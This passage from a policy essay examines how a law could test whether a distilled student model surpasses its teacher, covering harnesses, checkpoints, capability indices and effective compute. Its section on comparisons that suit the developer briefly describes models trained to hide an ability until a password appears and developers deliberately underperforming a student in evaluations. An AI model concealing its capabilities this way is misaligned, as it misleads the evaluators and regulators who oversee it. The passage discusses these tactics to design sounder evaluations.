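OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members explain that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.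 OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a similar effect.

Testing two models under identical conditions can therefore still favor one of them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it probably lowers their scores more than those of models trained without it. But a score from a harness built for particular tasks mostly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built it. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. For a law about students and teachers, the best compromise is probably to let each model use the general features that its developer provides to customers, and to forbid anything designed for the test tasks. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses. A regulator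 could do the same, but would have to say in advance which result determines whether the student has surpassed its teacher.

The table also shows how hard it is to equalise thinking time. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning at all, and the run at the max setting was the cheapest of the six. "The same amount of thinking" could mean the same setting, the same number of tokens or the same cost, and each would produce a different comparison. One company's "high" setting also may not match another's. The Next Web reports another example from OpenAI's launch post, in which Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark changed from 5.5% to 11.5% because the second figure came from a thinking level that customers couldn't buy. If a law is meant to limit what a developer can do with its own models, the comparison should include that level.

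### Versions, safeguards and tools

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they can release one version and keep another. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the 2025 results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. A capability profile built this way doesn't describe any single model. The assessor should take all of a model's scores from one version and identify that version by a digital fingerprint of its parameters. The EU's code already compares one model version with another. For the teacher, the natural choice is the version that supplied the training material, even if its developer has since replaced it.

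Safeguards matter most when comparing dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to help with hacking scores badly on a hacking test even if it is able to hack. If T refused half of the cyber tasks it could solve, its score would fall from 30 to 15, and S's lead would grow from 8 points to 23 without S being any better. If S refused everything, it would score zero, and its developer could present it as harmless. But anyone who holds the model's parameters can often remove its refusals with a little extra training. A comparison of abilities should therefore use versions of both models with the refusals removed.

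Tools can reverse a result even when both models have the same ones. If web search raised both S and T to 90% in factual recall, S's worst domain, and changed nothing else, S would average 66.9 and T 65.1. S would then pass the average test, which it fails without search. ARC Prize tests without tools unless it states otherwise, and avoids web search in particular because searching could leak the test tasks. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Users will have tools, so a regulator has good reason to test with them, provided both models get the same ones.

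### When the teacher is hard to name

Two experiments from 2026 show how slippery the word "teacher" has become. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, start from distillation in which the teacher corrects the student's own answers token by token. Some corrections fix a mistake in the reasoning, while others merely substitute the teacher's favourite wording. The researchers estimate for each token whether following the teacher would make a correct final answer more likely. They call this estimate the credit, and give the correction a weight of

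1 + 0.4 × credit

within limits of 0.001 and 3. Ordinary distillation gives every correction a weight of 1. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and the student was its 1.7-billion-parameter sibling. In other runs, the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, made the teacher from the student itself. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. One of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, normally uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. The researchers made a copy that used all 128. The copy was worse at first because the experts had never learned to work together, so the original taught it to behave normally again. Reinforcement learning then made the copy better than the original.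 Finally, the copy taught the original, which still used only 8 experts per layer.

| Experiment | Student and subject | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 22.6 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, code | 41.4 | 52.7 | 48.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, maths | 34.1 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 18.9 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
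| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | 32.5 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, maths | 51.1 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | 37.6 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 62.1 | 69.5 | 69.1 |

The scores are averages over several benchmarks. Both teams ran the Qwen models with thinking mode off, so these figures don't show which model would be ahead with it on. Chen and colleagues trained a separate student for each subject, so the 59.8 and the 69.1 come from different models. The maths and code scores for Qwen3-1.7B probably do too, since Wang and colleagues trained for the two subjects on different problems.

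Qwen3-4B appears in the table both as a teacher and as a student. In maths, the small student scores 0.9 points higher than the version that taught it, but 20 points lower than the version trained with reinforcement learning. The two versions are the same size and have nearly the same name.

The mixture-of-experts case is harder because the original model and its copy begin with identical parameters and differ only in how many experts are active. If a law defined a model by its parameters, the teacher and student would begin as the same model. They also swap roles halfway through. The definition of a version therefore has to include the number of experts active in both training and testing, because switching on more experts without retraining can make a model worse.

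By the end, Qwen3-30B-A3B is level with its teacher in maths but 22 points above where it started. If the law concerns only the distillation step, the student should be compared with its teacher, and the law would not cover the reinforcement learning that made the teacher strong. If the law is meant to stop models from improving themselves, the student should be compared with the original model. But then a developer who improved a model in almost any way and used distillation somewhere in the process would break the law.

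An earlier checkpoint of the same model is an even more convenient teacher. A developer could save a copy of the model every evening and use it as the next day's teacher. Each day's student might beat its teacher by less than the margin, but the gains would add up, as they do over a chain of separate models. To count the total gain, a legislator could treat all the checkpoints from one project as a single student and compare the last one with the teachers that existed when the project began.

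Sometimes the teacher is the same model as the student, but is given the answers. Chen and colleagues tested this method, called on-policy self-distillation, against their own. The teacher's prompt included the correct option for science questions or a worked solution for maths, and the student's did not. A teacher with the answers can score close to 100%, and no student will surpass it. Without them, the teacher is just the original model, and on that basis Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed its teacher in maths by 44.5 to 37.6. The student should be compared with the teacher without the answers, because the answers came from outside the model and neither side should have information during the test that the other lacks.

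Finally, a student may have several teachers. Wang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as models that combine the abilities of several specialists in this way. Suppose one specialist scores 80 in maths and 40 in coding, another scores 40 and 80, and their student scores 75 in both. The student's average of 75 is well above each teacher's 60, and it beats each teacher in one domain, but in both domains it scores below the better teacher. Under the definition of transcendence, which uses the best single teacher's average, this student would count as better than its teachers. It would not if it were compared with the highest teacher score in each domain. That comparison seems fairer, because the student has only gathered abilities that already existed. However, it could miss gains on tasks that need both skills at once, which neither specialist could do, so the assessor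 would have to include such tasks as a separate domain.

### Comparisons that suit the developer

Researchers who invent a distillation method want the student to look good. Wang and colleagues tested their students every ten training steps on the benchmarks they report and kept the best checkpoint for each method, while the teacher had only one version. They also tried five values for a number in their formula, which they set to 0.4. With 0.4, the small student scored 35.0 in maths, 0.9 points above the teacher's 34.1. With the other four values, it scored between 27.8 and 33.1, below the teacher. Because the lead was so small, the choice of checkpoint and value could easily have decided which model scored higher. Chen and colleagues chose their checkpoints on a separate validation set, which is safer.

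A developer who needed the student to stay below its teacher would have the opposite incentive. The developer could test the student's worst checkpoint, write weak prompts, limit its reasoning and leave its refusal behavior in place. Requiring equal elicitation effort would prevent much of this, if both models got the same staff hours and computing budget and the best result for each was counted. Someone other than the developer would have to do the elicitation. Requiring the developer to disclose any higher score its own staff had obtained would also help.

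Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. A developer could train a student the same way, and an assessor who could only send it prompts might never find out. The assessor therefore needs enough access to lightly retrain the student and see whether its scores jump.

A developer could also choose a stronger teacher by buying a few thousand answers from the best model on the market, mixing them into the training data and naming that model as the teacher. To prevent this, the law could count a model as a teacher in a domain only if it supplied a minimum share of the training material for that domain. The law would also need to specify the teacher's exact version. Otherwise, the developer could name the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-4B instead of the version that did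 the teaching.

Poor elicitation of the teacher causes the opposite error, a ban on a student that is still behind its teacher. This is likely when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer can't switch off the teacher's safeguards and may no longer have access to the old version. The other company might not help, because a low score for its model could get a competitor's model banned. An independent tester would need access to both models and would have to test the teacher while it still exists.

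Evaluators have to settle all of this before anyone sees the scores. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registration, in which evaluators commit to a plan before they run the test. OpenAI's launch of Astra shows why this would help. According to The Next Web, the company changed five figures after publishing the launch post. Written conditions also have to work for models that are expensive to run. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, yet the cheapest of its twelve Astra runs cost $17,332. A regulator would need a procedure for exceptions like that, because a developer could otherwise ask for one whenever a limit put its preferred model at a disadvantage.

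## Comparing by average scores and capability indices

The simplest way to compare two models tested under the same conditions is to average each model's scores. In the invented pair, S trails T by 2 points when all scores are weighted equally, but leads by 2 when factual recall is excluded.

Somewhere between those two cases the models tie. Let factual recall carry a share w of the total weight, and let the other six domains split the rest equally. S leads by 2 points on average in those six and trails by 26 in recall, so its overall lead is

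2 × (1 − w) − 26 × w = 2 − 28w

The lead is zero when w is 1/14, or about 7%, and S loses if recall counts for more than that. Equal weighting gives recall one seventh, twice the break-even share. The choice of equal weights therefore decides the result, even though it looks neutral, and a legislator could defend many others. S would be ahead if maths carried more than 27% of the weight and the other domains split the rest. It would also be ahead if offensive cyber carried more than 31%, and someone who wanted the law mainly because of hacking might well give that domain a third.

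An average also gives every percentage point the same weight, wherever it falls on the scale. But going from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 95% eliminates half. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or vice versa. A plain average is also fair only if both models took the same tests, which is a problem when the teacher is old and the best tests are new.

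### How an index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is meant to address both problems. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may be more able than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, so examiners estimate exam difficulty and pupil ability together.

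For a model m and a benchmark b, the formula is

predicted score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens towards either end, so a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for two models can't show which is more capable.

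The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
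| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used software to adjust them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many answers fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

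Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which suggests an index of 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which suggests 140. If the two benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the index that best fits both scores is about 142 rather than the average, 145, because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope and so counts for more.

The same thing can happen to the invented pair. If all seven domains had the same difficulty and slope, the index would rank S and T exactly as the plain average does, with T ahead. If factual recall instead has a slope of 0.4, the other six have a slope of 1, and every difficulty is 0, the best fit puts S at 0.47 and T at 0.46, so S has surpassed T. The shallow slope means that recall scores are weak evidence of general capability, so S's terrible recall lowers its index score less. That weight came from how other companies' models happened to score, not from a legislator's choice.

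Missing tests are easy to handle because the fit skips them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their results on B, along with the other models' results, put A and C on the same scale. This works badly for models with few scores, so they dropped any model with three or fewer. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

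In a legal comparison, though, skipping a test can distort the result. An index fitted without S's factual-recall score would overstate S's capability. A developer who needed S to stay below T would leave out maths instead. The assessor should therefore give both models every test on the list if both are still available. There is then much less need for an index to compare a single pair, and it is most useful for comparing a student with an ancestor that can no longer be run.

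The original error bars showed how far one model's capability could move before the overall misfit grew by 5%, which measures sensitivity rather than probability. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of values instead of a single best one. Epoch reports each model's mean and a 90% credible interval, the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5% of values. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. An assessor comparing S with T would do better to count how often S is above T across these sets than to check whether their intervals overlap, because errors in the two values may be correlated.

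Epoch AI fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly, and warns that a model's value can therefore shift slightly when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. As with leaderboard positions, another company's release could change whether a student is legal. To prevent this, the regulator would have to freeze the difficulties and slopes on a fixed date and estimate only the student's and teacher's capabilities.

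### How much one number captures

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but they use one because it is simple and works better than one might expect. The explanation goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor.

Language models show the same pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. A test's subject seems to make little difference to how models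 rank. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (1 would mean identical rankings).

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the variation the tasks shared, according to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for counting them. Even *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between the programming test HumanEval and the academic test MMLU-Pro, though MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks behind the paper's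 90% figure.

Release dates may explain a large part of the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested this on a July 2026 leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33), but the direction makes sense. Zhu notes that when Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, the average correlation between benchmarks dropped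 from 0.64 to 0.48.

A teacher and its student often come out within months of each other. In those cases, the finding that 2026 models beat 2023 models at everything doesn't show whether the teacher or the student is ahead.

In a more practical test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So one number captures most of the predictable variation, and extra numbers add a little.

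But even with 77% across a whole leaderboard, two models with the same average can differ a lot on a single benchmark. The typical error in Zhu's predictions from the plain average was 0.47 of a standard deviation. If the errors for two models are independent, models with identical averages would typically differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation on any one of these benchmarks.

Some of the remaining differences follow a pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the benchmark data accounts for about half the variation, and a second is borderline significant. Models that score high on the second component are good at long computer tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models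 tended to do better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch's analyst offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a developer who raises one underlying ability improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same in either world, but the analyst takes Claude's profile as a bit of evidence for the contingent one.

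Distilled models seem to be stronger evidence that abilities don't always rise together. phi-4, for instance, overtook its teacher in competition maths but answered almost no short factual questions correctly. A general factor estimated from ordinary models assumes that abilities rise together, but distillation lets a developer improve some without the rest. A capability index is therefore probably least reliable for the models that this law would cover.

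### More axes and their price

One remedy is to estimate several abilities instead of one. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks in steps) and legacy question-answering. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions. The four-axis index predicted held-out scores far better than a single-axis version.

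Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks had a score in it, and repeated runs of the method produced different axes unless further assumptions were added. One of these was that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. That assumption is sensible for forecasting, but it makes the method useless for this law if the student is the next release in its teacher's family, because the method would be biased from the start towards the answer "surpassed". Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed some older models differently.

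The four-axis model is also "compensatory", meaning that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another when a benchmark requires both. The Policy Lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit never stabilized. With four scores per model instead of one, S can also lead on two and trail on two, so the legislator still has to choose one of the five definitions.

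Theory gives a reason to expect trouble here. In 2024, Moritz Hardt and Guanhua Zhang proved a version of Arrow's theorem for benchmarks. *Metritocracy* (2025) summarises their work as describing an inherent trade-off between sensitivity and diversity. A collection is diverse if its tasks rank models differently, and sensitive if its overall ranking changes when something irrelevant changes. The invented pair shows why the two go together. If S led T in all seven domains, no choice of positive weights could reverse the result. Because each model leads in some domains, lowering recall's weight from 8% to 6% is enough to reverse it. A regulator could get a very stable result by testing only kinds of maths, but would then learn nothing about hacking.

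Under voting-style rules, a third model can reverse the ranking of two others, though this may be rare in practice. *Better than Average* (2021), which recommends ranking systems by pairwise wins, looked for such reversals in its data and found none when it used more than ten test items.

### Style without ability

Some scores don't belong in an average. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 paid raters then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends.

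The students barely improved on tests with known answers. Training on the conversations did not help with academic questions, factual recall or coding, and it sometimes lowered scores, even when the researchers added more data. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. In one example from the paper, an imitator explains a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT but gets it completely wrong. Under a legal test based on raters' preferences, those students could have counted as equal to their teacher even though they were far less capable.

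The paper dates from May 2023, and its experiments have held up better than its title. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a student on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, and its accuracy on that kind quickly approached ChatGPT's. They concluded that copying everything would take a far larger and more varied dataset. Developers later built such datasets. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, while phi-4's main training included roughly 4 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 27,000 times as much. Phi-4 beat its teacher at some things, though style may have helped it come so close on Arena-Hard, the test of open-ended chat.

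### A student with a higher average

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) also found an effect of style. It examined token-by-token teaching, where the size of each correction depends on how far apart the two models' probabilities are. On maths answers, the average gap was 3.5 times as large at tokens that carry wording and formatting as at tokens that carry mathematics, which means much of the training effort went into making the student write like its teacher.

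The method instead sets the size of the correction by comparing the student with its own earlier base version, from before developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. It then strengthens the behaviors the student has acquired since. The teacher is used only to block changes in a direction it doesn't support. When this block was removed in a test on a smaller student, that student's answers shrank to a few tokens and it scored zero on everything.

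An 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B, learned this way from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. It had averaged 37.03% before training.

| Test | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 77.08 | 80.42 | +3.34 |
| AIME25 | 60.00 | 68.96 | +8.96 |
| AIME26 | 72.29 | 67.50 | −4.79 |
| HMMT25 | 42.50 | 48.75 | +6.25 |
| AMC23 | 95.31 | 97.34 | +2.03 |
| MATH500 | 95.74 | 93.70 | −2.04 |
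| Average | 73.82 | 76.11 | +2.29 |

The student passes the average and majority tests, and it passes the any-domain test for any margin below about 9 points. It fails the all-domain test. Fang and colleagues tested the final version of each student rather than the best version from training, which makes the result more credible than some similar results.

The result is still narrow, because the training questions and all six tests are mathematics. The tests come mostly from contests, and three are the same American exam in different years, so that exam supplies half of the average. Nobody measured whether the student had improved or worsened at coding, factual knowledge, following instructions or dangerous capabilities. Both models ran with thinking mode off. Although the teacher is larger overall, it activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, fewer than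 the student's 8 billion.

Even within mathematics, which model leads depends on how the scores are weighted. The four AIME and HMMT sets have 30 problems each, AMC23 has 40 and MATH500 has 500. The published average counts each test equally. Counting each problem equally instead puts the teacher ahead, 89.8% to 89.0%. Both methods are defensible. Counting by test keeps MATH500's mostly easy problems from dominating the average, while counting by problem keeps a set of 30 from mattering as much as a set of 500. A law that required a "higher average" without specifying whether to average over tests or problems would leave that choice to whoever did the calculation.

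Fang and colleagues trained four other students with the same method, using various teachers. None had a higher average than its teacher, but two beat their teachers on two tests each. If no margin is required, three of the five students surpassed their teachers under the any-domain test and one did under the average test.

### An index in a law

One argument for using an index is that it is hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a student to one benchmark fairly easily, but has to change many scores to move an index, and the weights are set by a formula, not negotiated. Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether or not they are good for the developer. These safeguards do little to stop a developer who needs a low score, since the simplest way to get one is to make the student worse at things that customers don't need.

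The better argument for an index is that its scores stay comparable over time. Models eventually score close to 100% on any fixed set of tests, and after that the set can't show whether a new student is better than an old teacher. An index can still show this because its maintainers add newer, harder benchmarks to the same scale. This makes it useful to a legislator who wants to compare the latest student with the first teacher in a long chain.

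A capability index also tracks models' time horizons, which matter for automated research. METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. On the 2025 data, Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), against a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data to check. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which gives a legislator some idea of what a margin of 1 or 2 points would permit. The gap can also be converted into an amount of computing power, but that has its own problems.

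However, gains and losses cancel in an index just as they do in a plain average. That is tolerable in a general measure of progress but a serious flaw in a safety rule. For example, if one benchmark in a plain average of 39 (the number in Epoch's index when it published its analysis of Claude) tested hacking, a student that improved from 38% to 100% on it would gain only 1.6 points overall. A 62-point drop on a trivia benchmark would cancel that gain. A fitted index would use different weights, but a single benchmark among dozens would still count for little. Epoch says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

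The general index barely measures hacking in the first place, because its pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index, and it also publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. A regulator could compare student and teacher on each of these scales, which amounts to an any-domain test with better measures.

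A law that relied on the general index alone could leave out the most worrying models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber index but no general one, so it could not have been compared with its teacher or its student under such a law.

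## Comparing by effective compute

Effective compute measures how far a student is ahead of its teacher. A legislator can't judge from a 2-point lead on an average or an index whether the student is slightly better or much better. A model's effective compute is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that a fixed reference recipe would need to reach the model's measured performance. If a student has twice its teacher's effective compute, the reference recipe would need twice as many operations to match the student as to match the teacher, however many the student's own training took.

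### From scores to operations

The assessor starts by choosing a reference family, which is a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. Every member takes the same tests as S and T, under the same conditions. The assessor then fits a line to the average scores:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

C is the number of operations a model took to train, a is a constant, and the slope b is the number of points that the family gains when compute rises tenfold. Solving for C gives the compute that matches any score:

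C_eff = 10^((score − a) / b)

Suppose a reference family has three models, trained with 4 × 10²³, 4 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, with average scores of 48.9, 54.9 and 60.9. The slope is 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. T also took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and averages 60.9, so its effective compute equals its actual compute. S averages 2 points less, so its effective compute is 10^(−2/6), or about 0.46, times T's, which is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. S took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the reference recipe would have needed about nine times as much compute to match its score.

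Without factual recall, S leads by 2 points instead of trailing by 2. The slope is an assumption, and a family that improved more slowly would give different figures:

| Domains compared (invented scores) | S's lead in points | S's effective compute relative to T's, slope of 6 | The same, slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | −2 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| All except factual recall | +2 | 2.15 | 4.6 |

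A shallower slope pushes the ratio further from 1, because each point then takes more compute to gain. But whatever the slope, the model with the higher average also has the higher effective compute, as long as scores in the reference family rise with compute. With a margin of zero, the measure therefore gives the same result as the average test, and the choice of weights matters as much as before.

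The slope matters when a law allows a margin. Suppose students may have up to three times their teacher's effective compute. Without factual recall, the same scores would make S legal if the slope is 6 and illegal if it is 3.

### Where the measure comes from

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements that researchers had measured on different tests. To calculate it, researchers score a model trained with compute C, apply an improvement, such as better prompts or extra training on a teacher's answers, and score the model again. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved recipe would have needed to reach the second score. The gain is C′ / C. A model's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by this gain, so the factor of nine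 is S's gain.

Davidson and colleagues apply the same arithmetic as for the invented pair in one of their estimates. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and they estimate that it used ten times as much training compute. Replacing one program for running a model as an agent with a more elaborate one raised the score from 32 to 71. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this figure very uncertain because the trend is based on only two models.

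Davidson and colleagues also estimated a gain for distillation. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. This extra training took about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute ChatGPT had taken, so they assumed a range of 4 to 24 times Orca's total and settled on a gain of about 10. They added that the method could not improve the largest models, because it needs a larger and better teacher. That claim looks too strong now that phi-4 has overtaken GPT-4o in competition maths.

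In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a version of this comparison that works even when a developer keeps its training compute secret. They compressed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks into three components, which together captured about 97% of the variation. Within each family, the main component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute.

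For any particular task, they combine the three components into one capability figure P. They fit P = w × log(C) + b to the Llama 2 family, which Meta released in 2023, and solve for the compute:

log(C_eff) = (P − b) / w

A model's effective compute is the number of operations the Llama 2 recipe would have needed to match it. The line relates compute to P instead of a percentage, and a separate S-shaped curve turns P into a predicted score. This avoids a flaw in the simple method above, whose straight line would eventually predict scores over 100%. P also weights the components differently for different tasks, so a model can have one effective compute for programming and another for common sense.

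The reference family has to reach the level of the models being compared. The smallest Llama 2 model took 8.4 × 10²² operations to train, and the largest has ten times as many parameters. T took nearly 500 times as much compute as the smallest. A modest extrapolation can work well. For example, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from much weaker models. But extending the Llama 2 line to T would be little better than a guess, so a regulator would need a newer family with a member near T's level. If no developer offered one, someone would have to train a model as large as T just to measure T.

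### When pure imitation puts a student ahead

The conversion is most trustworthy when the student, the teacher and the reference models are trained with the same recipe on the same kind of text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) came close to these conditions at Apple in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some teachers were smaller than their students. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the actual next word, so neither an answer key nor human-written targets could help them surpass the teacher.

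The experiments measured prediction loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss at each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on that token. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes at several compute budgets. In another, the researchers kept four students fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data. A third set covered as wide a range of teacher-student pairs as possible.

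They fitted the results with this law:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it learned from. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants, which the researchers estimated from 697 results.

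The final bracket shrinks as the student gets larger and sees more data, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The two factors in the middle grow as the teacher improves, because a much better teacher is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, this difficulty outweighs the benefit of better teaching, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

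Everything added to L_T in this formula is positive, so the student's predicted loss is always higher than its teacher's. In the experiments, however, when the teacher had 2.72 billion parameters or fewer, larger students with enough compute reached a lower loss than the teacher. The formula fits the results to within about 1%, so these leads must have been small. It is a good guide to a student's loss, but a regulator couldn't use it to predict whether the student will surpass its teacher.

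The leads were also temporary. As a larger student trained on more of the teacher's output, its loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, so with enough examples it becomes a copy of it. Busbridge and colleagues don't claim to explain why the student gets ahead first. A student could therefore surpass its teacher at one point in a training run and only match it some weeks later.

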